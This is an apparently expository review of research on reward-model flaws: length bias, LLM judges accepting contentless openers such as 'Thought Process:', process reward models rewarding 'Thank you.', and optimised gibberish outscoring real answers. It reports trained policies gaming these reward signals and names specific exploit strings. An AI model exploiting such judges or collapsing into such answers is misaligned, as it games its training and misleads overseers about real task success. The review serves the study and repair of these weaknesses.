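The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect them. On WebGPT, length accounts for about half of the variance in scores within a set, although the data only slightly favours longer answers. A correlation measures how closely scores track length, not how many points length adds, so a small bonus for length can account for most of the variation in scores if the reward model has learned little else. The WebGPT model is less than 6 percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

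Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero. The model's confident judgments usually favoured the longer answer, as did most of its confident mistakes.

They then trained policies with these reward models and asked how much of the increase in reward came from longer outputs. They sorted outputs from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bucket:

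$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bucket $b$ and $N$ is the total. The non-length gain was 2.0% of the total gain on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The shift to longer outputs therefore accounted for about 98%, 47% and 73% of the total gain, respectively.

The WebGPT figure is unreliable because training made outputs so much longer that few length buckets contained outputs from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the non-length share was 15.1%. The method also attributes to length any gain from features that come with it, such as extra facts in longer answers if the reward model gives higher scores for facts. These figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the effect of length itself.

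### Newer reward models

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, then measured how their scores depend on length. They gave a small network only the number of tokens in each answer and trained it to produce outputs that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. The best possible output is the average score at each length, possibly shifted and rescaled, so the fitted curve shows the shape of the relationship but not how many points the score changes with length.

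Below 100 tokens, the curve rises in a nearly straight line. Beyond that it is much flatter, and in some cases it falls slightly. If this shape is typical, length distorts a comparison between a one-word response and a paragraph far more than one between two long essays. But the curve averages over prompts, so part of the rise could come from the kinds of questions that get short answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more closely in *One Bias After Another*. For each maths problem in GSM8K, they used a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect solution of similar length (184 words), and a much more verbose rewrite of the correct solution (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column is for a correction described below.

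| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model, the oldest of the five, can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but when the lengths differ, it usually scores the more verbose one higher. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data. Rewriting may also have made some solutions worse, in which case part of the penalty for length would be reasonable.

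On RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, all five models tend to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. Four of the models thus seem to favour long answers on RewardBench 2 but short ones on the GSM8K test. The RewardBench 2 correlations pool answers that differ in prompt and quality, so they are poor evidence of a preference for length itself. The GSM8K test isolates length better, but it covers only maths.

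### Additive and interacting effects

Suppose that several answers make different claims, such as "freedom is the greatest thing" and "love is the greatest thing", and that each claim $c$ can be stated at different lengths $\ell$. In the simplest case, the score is

$$r(c,\ell) = v(c) + f(\ell)$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of the claim to the reward model and $f(\ell)$ depends only on length. For two claims A and B at the same length,

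$$r(A,\ell) - r(B,\ell) = v(A) - v(B)$$

When claims are stated at the same length, the length term $f$ cancels, so their order is the same whether each is a few words or an essay. $f$ remains in comparisons between different lengths, so a long statement of the worse claim can outscore a short statement of the better one. This argument does not depend on the shape of $f$. A curve that rises and then flattens, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, is still additive if every claim follows it.

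If length interacts with content, the score has a third term:

$$r(c,\ell) = v(c) + f(\ell) + i(c,\ell)$$

The gap between A and B then includes $i(A,\ell) - i(B,\ell)$, which can change with length and reverse the order. All the scores in this example are invented:

| Claim | Additive, one word | Additive, paragraph | Interacting, one word | Interacting, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
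| Love | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

In the additive case, freedom scores one point higher than love at both lengths, although the paragraph about love scores two points higher than the single word "freedom". In the interacting case, freedom scores higher than love as a single word but lower as a paragraph. Paragraphs score 3.0 points higher than words on average in both cases, so a study that reports only the average effect of length can't distinguish the two. In the interacting case, subtracting 3.0 points from every paragraph's score would still leave the paragraph about freedom below the one about love.

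A simple calculation can separate them:

$$D = \big[r(A,\text{long}) - r(B,\text{long})\big] - \big[r(A,\text{short}) - r(B,\text{short})\big]$$

$D$ is 0 in the additive example and −2.0 in the other. An interaction doesn't always reverse the ranking. For example, if freedom led by only 0.2 points as a paragraph, $D$ would be −0.8 and the one-word ranking would still hold.

### A test of the same claims at three lengths

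The most direct evidence would come from ranking the same claims stated in one word, one sentence and one paragraph. Each length needs its own version of the question, because a paragraph is a bad answer to a request for one word. Using different prompts causes no problem for $D$, since each gap compares answers to the same prompt and the prompt's constant cancels. Researchers would also need several versions of each sentence and paragraph, because wording affects the score. In the one-word study, capital letters alone moved one reward model's score for "love" by almost a point, and a paragraph can be worded in many more ways. The correlation between two independent sets of paragraphs about the same claims would show how well any one-word ranking could predict the paragraph ranking.

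There appears to be no published study of this kind. Fein and colleagues' GSM8K test comes closest, but it lacks verbose incorrect solutions, so its results could fit either a uniform penalty on long text or a penalty that falls mainly on long correct solutions. Its shortest answers also average well over 100 words.

Some other results hint at an interaction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had judges rate the sycophancy of responses from Google's Gemini models. Sycophancy ratings rose with length when users appealed to authority (a correlation of 0.55) but fell slightly when users sought praise for themselves (−0.16), where the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. The paper claims too much when it argues that a judge biased by length alone would show a positive correlation everywhere. An additive bonus for length could still produce a negative correlation if the short responses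 were much more sycophantic.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reports a result that is harder to explain with an additive term. When one kind of optimised nonsense was extended from 1,792 to 2,048 tokens, its average score rose from about 7 to above 30. Ordinary answers show no such jump in any of the length studies, so the effect probably depends on the particular tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that sensible claims also interact with length.

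### Corrections and what they changed

The earliest of these corrections changes the training data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. The correlation between length and score fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 9 percentage points on all three. Some of that loss is expected if the test pairs still favour longer answers, because preferring length raises accuracy on such pairs. It worked better to add pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question beats a preferred answer to a different question. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy.

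Another approach, *ODIN* (2024), trains a reward model with separate output heads for length and quality, so that developers can use the quality head alone. Zhao and colleagues compared ODIN with a fixed penalty per token and with their own method, which trains the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with the fitted length curve. The table gives accuracy on test pairs, split by whether annotators chose the longer or the shorter answer.

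| Correction | Qwen, longer chosen | Qwen, shorter chosen | Gemma, longer chosen | Gemma, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Separate length head | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The fitted curve comes closest to equal accuracy on the two groups, and none of the corrections changes overall accuracy by more than 1.4 points. But equal accuracy may not be the right target, because if longer answers are often better, a reward model whose scores don't correlate with length has lost some useful information. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the ideal correlation is zero.

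Calibration after training leaves the reward model unchanged. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume that each score is a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the scores of answers with similar lengths and subtract it. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A version that also applied a fixed length penalty raised the benchmark score by 3.11 points on average.

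This method assumes that longer answers are no better on average, which is doubtful for the reasons above. It also assumes that the score is the true reward plus a length bias, but a one-word test requires a stronger assumption. Even if the bias depends only on length, the true reward could rank essays about freedom and love differently from the words "freedom" and "love".

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) calibrated leading reward models, and the correlation between length and score across all prompts fell close to zero. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation changed sign in three of four models on general instructions and grew stronger in all four on GSM8K. Policies learn from comparisons within a prompt, so the correlation across all prompts can make a correction look more successful than it is.

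Fein and colleagues instead correct the hidden state. They subtract the average hidden state of concise solutions from that of verbose ones, which gives a direction $p$ of length 1, and remove that direction from every response:

$$h' = h - \langle p, h\rangle\, p$$

This brings accuracy on verbose solutions closer to accuracy on concise ones for all five models, as the last column of the GSM8K table shows. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 falls from 70.1% to 69.3%.

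Developers can also penalise length while training a policy, but this may have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall. The researchers interpret these results as a shift of optimisation pressure from length to confidence, although accuracy fell much more than confidence rose.

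A fixed penalty or a calibration curve subtracts the same amount from all answers of equal length, so it can't reorder single-token answers or repair an interaction. (Huang and colleagues measure length in characters, so their fixed penalty would subtract 0.007 points more from "opportunity" than from "love".) Retraining the reward model or removing a direction from its hidden states can reorder single-token answers, which could make the ranking better or worse.

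None of these studies reports how well its correction works on one-word or one-sentence answers. Calibration may be especially unreliable there because it needs many scored answers of similar length. If a dataset has few very short answers, Huang and colleagues' method has to estimate the bias in those answers' scores from longer ones, in the range where Zhao and colleagues found that scores change fastest with length.

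## Answers without content that judges accept

Scalar reward models tend to give very short answers low scores, but some judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that went wrong for this reason. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its answers to 30,000 questions. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were sentences like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

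The judge's task was fairly easy. In this reference-based set-up, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. It outputs YES (a reward of 1) if the response's final answer matches the reference and NO (a reward of 0) if it doesn't. The judge doesn't need to solve the problem to see that "Thought Process:" matches no reference answer.

If a judge accepts contentless openers often enough, a policy earns more reward by giving one than by answering. Suppose the policy can solve a share $p$ of the questions and the judge accepts the opener on a share $f$ of them. If the judge is otherwise accurate, real answers earn an average reward of $p$ and the opener earns $f$. With $f$ at about 0.9, real answers would have earned more only if the policy solved more than about 90% of the questions.

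### Acceptance rates and agreement with people

Zhao, Liu and colleagues then tested many judges with ten contentless strings. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, such as a colon. The other six were openers, such as "Thought process:", "Solution" and the word for "solution" in three other languages. They submitted each string as the response to about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Two of these, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general subjects. The other three contain maths problems: GSM8K is at school level, MATH is harder, and AIME comes from a competition for strong students. None of the strings answers a question, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

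To measure how well the judges handle ordinary answers, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 500 questions from the same datasets. Five of them checked each answer against the reference and took a majority vote. They report each judge's agreement with that vote as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and humans agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each accepted answers at their usual rate, independently of the other. If both accept half the answers, $p_e$ is 0.5, and agreement on 95% of answers gives a kappa of 0.90. A judge that rejected every answer would have a kappa of 0.

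The table shows ten judges, all models from 2024 and 2025. The second column gives the average rate over the strings and datasets, and the third gives the rate for the judge's worst combination of the two. The last column is accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of reference-based judging with human labels. There are no kappa values for Claude Sonnet 4 and o1.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Kappa with humans | VerifyBench accuracy |
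|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – | 95.7% |
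| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by kappa, barely predicts how often it accepts a contentless one. Qwen2.5 72B and Multi-sub RM have nearly the same kappa, but Qwen2.5 72B accepts contentless strings about sixty times as often. General-Verifier has the lowest kappa of the eight judges with a kappa value, yet it accepts fewer of these strings than GPT-4o. Across those eight judges, the rank correlation between high kappa and a low false positive rate is about 0.1. Eight judges are too few to estimate a correlation well, but a developer who chose by kappa alone could easily have picked Qwen2.5 72B, the judge from the failed training run.

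Acceptance rates also vary widely by string and dataset. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepts a blank space 35.9% of the time and a comma 0.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate is 0.7% on Multi-subject RLVR and 28.2% on AIME, while GPT-4o's average is much higher on GSM8K than on AIME. A policy in training can exploit a single string that works, so the highest rate matters more than the average. Strings outside the original ten can also work. The researchers searched a large collection of sentences for ones similar to the openers and found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepts on half of the GSM8K questions.

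A low false positive rate isn't always a good sign. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, has the lowest rate in its family, but its kappa is just 0.10.

### Why a judge might accept a blank

Among the Qwen2.5 models, false positives rise sharply from 0.5 billion parameters to 1.5–3 billion, fall at 7 and 14 billion, and rise again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally. A judge that does this outputs YES because its own answer matches the reference, regardless of what the policy wrote.

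To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the explanation doesn't account for this smaller drop. The researchers recommend leaving the question out when judging maths, but note that judges often need it for open-ended answers.

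The judge must do more than solve the problem, because if it always ignored the response, it would accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, and its kappa would be far below 0.88. More likely, it compares its own answer with the response's when the response contains one, and relies on its own solution alone when the response doesn't. If so, the judge uses a different procedure for contentless responses than for ordinary ones, and there is little reason to expect its judgments on one kind to predict its judgments on the other.

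Asking the judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably help. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5 72B's average rate of accepting answers without content fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR. But Qwen2.5 7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, perhaps because writing out its reasoning let it solve the problem.

### Teaching a judge to reject first sentences

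Zhao, Liu and colleagues fixed the problem with extra training data. They started from 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label of YES or NO. They drew 20,000 of these questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical first sentence only restates what the question asks for, such as the median donation in a class. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, made sure none matched the ten test strings, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data.

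Other researchers trained Multi-sub RM from the same model on the original 160,000 examples, so comparing against it can separate the effect of the 20,000 sentences from that of the rest.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Kappa with humans | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% |
| 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% |
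| The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% |

The extra sentences nearly eliminated the remaining false positives and left agreement with people about the same. (A kappa difference of 0.01 corresponds to two or three of the 500 answers.) A judge's verdicts on contentless answers can therefore change while its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly do. But most of the fall in false positives came earlier, when the rate fell from 12.6% to 1.1% with the ordinary training examples, which also raised kappa. Part of that earlier fall may be due to the prompt, because the researchers tested the untrained model with a different one.

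The labels on those 160,000 examples provide further, perhaps stronger, evidence. They came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which accepts contentless strings two thirds of the time. Multi-sub RM was trained on its verdicts on ordinary answers and reached a similar kappa, yet accepts contentless strings only 1.1% of the time. Evidently, judges can agree on ordinary answers and still differ widely on contentless ones.

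Ordinary training data made Multi-sub RM more robust, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that it made another judge more accurate and easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to check maths answers and tested it on answers that a rule-based checker hadn't accepted. Its average precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy found ways to fool the fine-tuned judge, a problem the researchers didn't see with the original.

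Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tested several judges on empty characters and garbled text. Judges that write out their reasoning were easy to fool, while those trained to output a verdict directly were much more robust. But giving a direct verdict doesn't by itself make a judge robust. Zhao, Liu and colleagues prompted general-purpose judges to answer only YES or NO, and Llama 3 70B still accepted four out of five contentless answers.

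This evidence doesn't show that the two kinds of judgment are fully independent. The repaired judge's kappa comes from answers by one language model told to explain its reasoning, so it wouldn't show whether the judge had started rejecting very short correct answers. That change is plausible because the 20,000 negative examples are all one sentence long. Judges may also err toward acceptance on ordinary answers, as they do on blank ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers, although that share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

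In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested their repaired judge only on fixed responses and never used it to train a policy. The survey describes a later experiment in which Li did train policies against a hardened judge. With the original judge, policies collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, mostly into empty answers. Li then searched for strings that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted about 9% to 31% of the time.

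### How "Thank you." became a good solution

Process reward models can make a similar mistake for a different reason. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K, a public dataset in which people labelled the steps of maths solutions as correct or incorrect. It worked well on ordinary solutions. When it picked from 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. It also located the first error in flawed solutions slightly better than the best earlier model in the comparison.

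The researchers then trained policies with the process reward model as their only source of reward. The policies improved at first, and the best one gained nearly 10 percentage points on average across five maths benchmarks. But with more training, the policies began to give answers such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. In one run this happened around training step 270, when accuracy fell sharply while the process rewards kept rising. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed.

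The cause lies in what the model can see when it scores a step. For a response with steps $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a prompt $x$, the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = R(x, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

which doesn't depend on any later step. "Thank you." therefore gets the same score as the polite opening of a correct solution and as the entire response. It contains no mathematical error, so a model trained to detect errors may well score it highly. As an assessment of the step, the score is defensible. As an assessment of the whole answer, it is absurd, because the answer stops there.

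The way Cheng and colleagues combined the step rewards probably made matters worse. Adding them up had caused policies to collapse almost immediately, into responses that discussed a problem without solving it. The researchers instead based the reward approximately on the worst step:

$$\text{reward} \approx \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

Another step can lower this minimum but never raise it. If each step of a real solution has a 95% chance of avoiding a low score, a ten-step solution avoids one only about 60% of the time. "Thank you." is a single step, so it has to avoid a low score only once. The researchers don't make this argument and attribute the behavior only to the model's inability to see later steps, but the arithmetic shows why training would push a policy toward a single harmless step instead of a long solution.

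A separate failure in the same study also involved too few steps. Training methods often subtract a baseline from the reward, so that a policy learns from whether a response did better than others to the same prompt. One version subtracts $b$, the average reward per step in the other responses, at every step. Counting from the first step, a response with $n$ steps then has the advantage

$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_j - b) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j \;-\; n\,b$$

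Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.5. The advantage is 0.4 for a response with one step and 0 for a response with five. Since the software separated steps at blank lines, the policy stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into one step. These answers had plenty of content. When Cheng and colleagues switched to a baseline without this bias, the policies still ended up writing "Thank you.", so the biased baseline didn't cause that failure.

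Adding correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems worked better. On these problems, the policy also earned a reward for a correct final answer. A blank answer never earns that reward, and training stayed stable. Cheng and colleagues also suggested process reward models that write out their assessments and can read the whole response. *ScalePRM* (2025) later found that policies could exploit such models too, by adding an unrelated problem they could solve.

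How a process reward model learns to score steps also affects how readily policies exploit it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained policies with an ordinary process reward model and with one that had learned without human labels. Policies tended to exploit the ordinary model quickly, while exploitation of the other was rarer and usually milder. Both models learned from the solutions in PRM800K, so the difference comes from how each learned to score them.

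### Cut-off answers and newer judges

Answers that hit a length limit are a less extreme case, since they usually contain something to judge, but they can become very common. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used judges to supply the reward for training on legal and financial questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer. Average length rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The longer answers may have been more useful, more padded or both, but the judges' rewards didn't stop policies from reaching the limit.

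Judges do often mark such answers down. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a judge typically gave them 0 or 1, where 2 appears to be the top score. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues provide a more detailed comparison using newer judges. They fine-tuned small language models to coach dental hygiene students and had five judges score the feedback on seven metrics. Of 400 responses from two versions of one model, 35 were cut off at the length limit. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, first for the cut-off responses and then for the other 365.

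| Judge | Completeness | Instruction following | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.99 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.27 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 0.99 |

Most scores were lower for the cut-off responses, and every judge scored them lower on instruction following. Granite's relevance score barely changed, while the other four judges' relevance scores fell by at least 0.37. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off responses slightly more complete, which DeShong and colleagues count as a failure.

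That verdict on GPT-6.1 Sol is too harsh. Nearly all the cut-off responses contained the feedback, followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text up to the limit. Such a response can cover every important clinical point before that text begins, so a high completeness score may be right. The 0.026-point difference is also tiny, equivalent to fewer than four of the 35 responses moving up one level on a five-level scale. Granite's result is harder to justify, because unrelated text should make a response less relevant.

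With only 35 cut-off responses and no confidence intervals, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The table also compares different responses, and the ones that ran on may have been worse from the start. Scoring the same responses with and without the extra text would separate the effect of that text from the effect of the responses' original quality.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) contains an accidental comparison of this kind. Software had cut some answers or reference answers to 300 or 500 characters before they reached the judge. After fixing this, the researchers had 449 items judged again with the full text. The verdict changed on 52, 33 to incorrect and 19 to correct, and stayed the same on the other 88%. The judge may have been slightly too lenient with the shortened text, although a split at least this uneven would occur by chance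 about 7% of the time.

An 88% match is less impressive if the judge gives most items the same verdict. If a judge accepted 90% of the items both times but chose them independently, its verdicts would still match 82% of the time. The final answer may also have come before the cut in many items, in which case the judge had enough to grade them both times.

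## Random and optimised nonsense

Nobody would prefer a string of random tokens to a real answer, so a reward model that scores nonsense above a good answer has made an error. Leading reward models almost never make this error on random nonsense, but they almost always make it on nonsense that researchers found by optimising for a high score.

### Average and extreme scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* tested two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers scored an answer by GPT-5, eight strings of 2,048 random tokens, and eight strings from each of two sets of optimised nonsense, here called A and B. The table gives average scores and the share of strings that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

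| Response | Llama-based, average | Llama-based, beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based, average | Qwen-based, beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised nonsense, set A | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised nonsense, set B | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model scores GPT-5's answers 20.9 points above random tokens, which implies odds of about a billion to one that an annotator would prefer GPT-5's answers. It scores Set A 16.2 points above GPT-5's answers, which implies odds of about ten million to one that an annotator would prefer Set A. The ranking is clear enough, though the size of such gaps means little.

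On the Qwen-based model, eight of the 800 random strings (1%) beat GPT-5, and all eight could belong to a single prompt on which GPT-5's answer happened to score badly. Set B's failures to beat GPT-5 on that model also cluster, with 48 of the 57 coming from six prompts on which every string in the set failed.

The researchers argue that unfamiliarity alone can't explain the optimised strings' high scores, because random tokens are unfamiliar too and score low. They're right, but this rules out only a general tendency to score strange text highly. The optimised strings are still as different from anything an annotator compared as the random tokens are.

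Low scores for random text don't show that a reward model has learned to reject nonsense, because, by a rough calculation, random sampling would never find a string that scores as high as Set A's average. On the Llama-based model, the lowest of the eight random strings for a prompt scored −4.16 on average and the highest −2.33. Eight draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.85 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.64. Set A's average is then about 58 standard deviations above the random average, and a normal variable gets that far with a probability of roughly $10^{-724}$.

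But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{10,460}$ strings of 2,048 tokens. Even if their scores followed a normal curve, more than $10^{9,700}$ of them would score above set A's average. A normal curve shouldn't be trusted 58 standard deviations from its centre, but a low average and a narrow spread are still compatible with an enormous number of high-scoring strings, and a test on 800 random ones provides no information about them. A low average for nonsense therefore doesn't show that a reward model is robust. For example, the search behind set B raised its strings' average score on the Llama-based model from −18.15, far below that of random tokens, to 43.78.

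### The last 256 tokens

For set A on the Llama-based model, the researchers also scored prefixes of the strings at 256-token intervals. The shortest prefixes scored below zero on average, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. At 1,792 tokens the average was still 10 points below that of GPT-5's answers. The jump mentioned earlier, from about 7 to above 30, came only in the last 256 tokens.

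Scores for the first seven eighths of these strings would place them below GPT-5's answers, but the complete strings nearly always scored higher than those answers. Prefix scores were much more reliable for ordinary answers, probably because a language model writes them without reference to the reward model, so the end is usually much like the beginning. An optimiser that keeps whatever raises the complete string's score does not select for high-scoring prefixes. The reliability of prefix scores on ordinary answers is therefore poor evidence that they are reliable on text optimised against the reward model.

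The jump also shows that a score isn't a sum of points for the parts, since the final hidden state can depend on any combination of earlier tokens. The last 256 tokens might score highly alone, or the pattern might have to continue for long enough. The researchers favour the second explanation, but cutting strings from the end can't distinguish the two, because every cut both removes the final tokens and shortens the string. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, and the full string with its middle removed, would help distinguish them. The researchers didn't run the truncation test on set B or on the Qwen-based model, so the jump may be specific to one search.

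### Heavy and light tails

Whether extreme scores matter in training depends partly on how often the starting model produces them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* with reward models that are now well out of date, but their mathematics still applies. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error, and ask whether a KL penalty can protect a policy from the error.

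The answer depends on the upper tail of the scores. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the starting model scores above $t$. The distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\bar F(t)$ goes to infinity for every $a > 0$. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose that the starting model's average score is 0 and that a policy copies it except in a share $c/t$ of its responses, which it draws only from those that score above $t$. This raises the average reward by roughly $c$ or more, at a KL cost of about

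$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

The table gives this quantity in nats for a gain of $c = 1$. The heavy-tailed example has $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, and the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses changed | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.46 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.09 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 500 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain reward with less KL divergence by using rarer, more extreme responses. It can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence while nearly all its responses stay the same. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. With the normal distribution, shifting every response up by one point takes only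 0.5 nats, and getting the same gain from extreme responses takes far more.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens to see which case applies. A reward model based on Pythia 1.4B gave them nearly normally distributed scores. Scores from Starling 7B, a larger reward model, were slightly right-skewed, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. They put more weight on 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B Chat, for which Starling's scores looked roughly normal. This was the right choice, since a policy normally starts as a chat model and the penalty for moving away from that model depends on what it is likely to write. They also acknowledge that they didn't search the whole space of strings. A sample of 30,000 provides little information about events rarer than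 one in 30,000.

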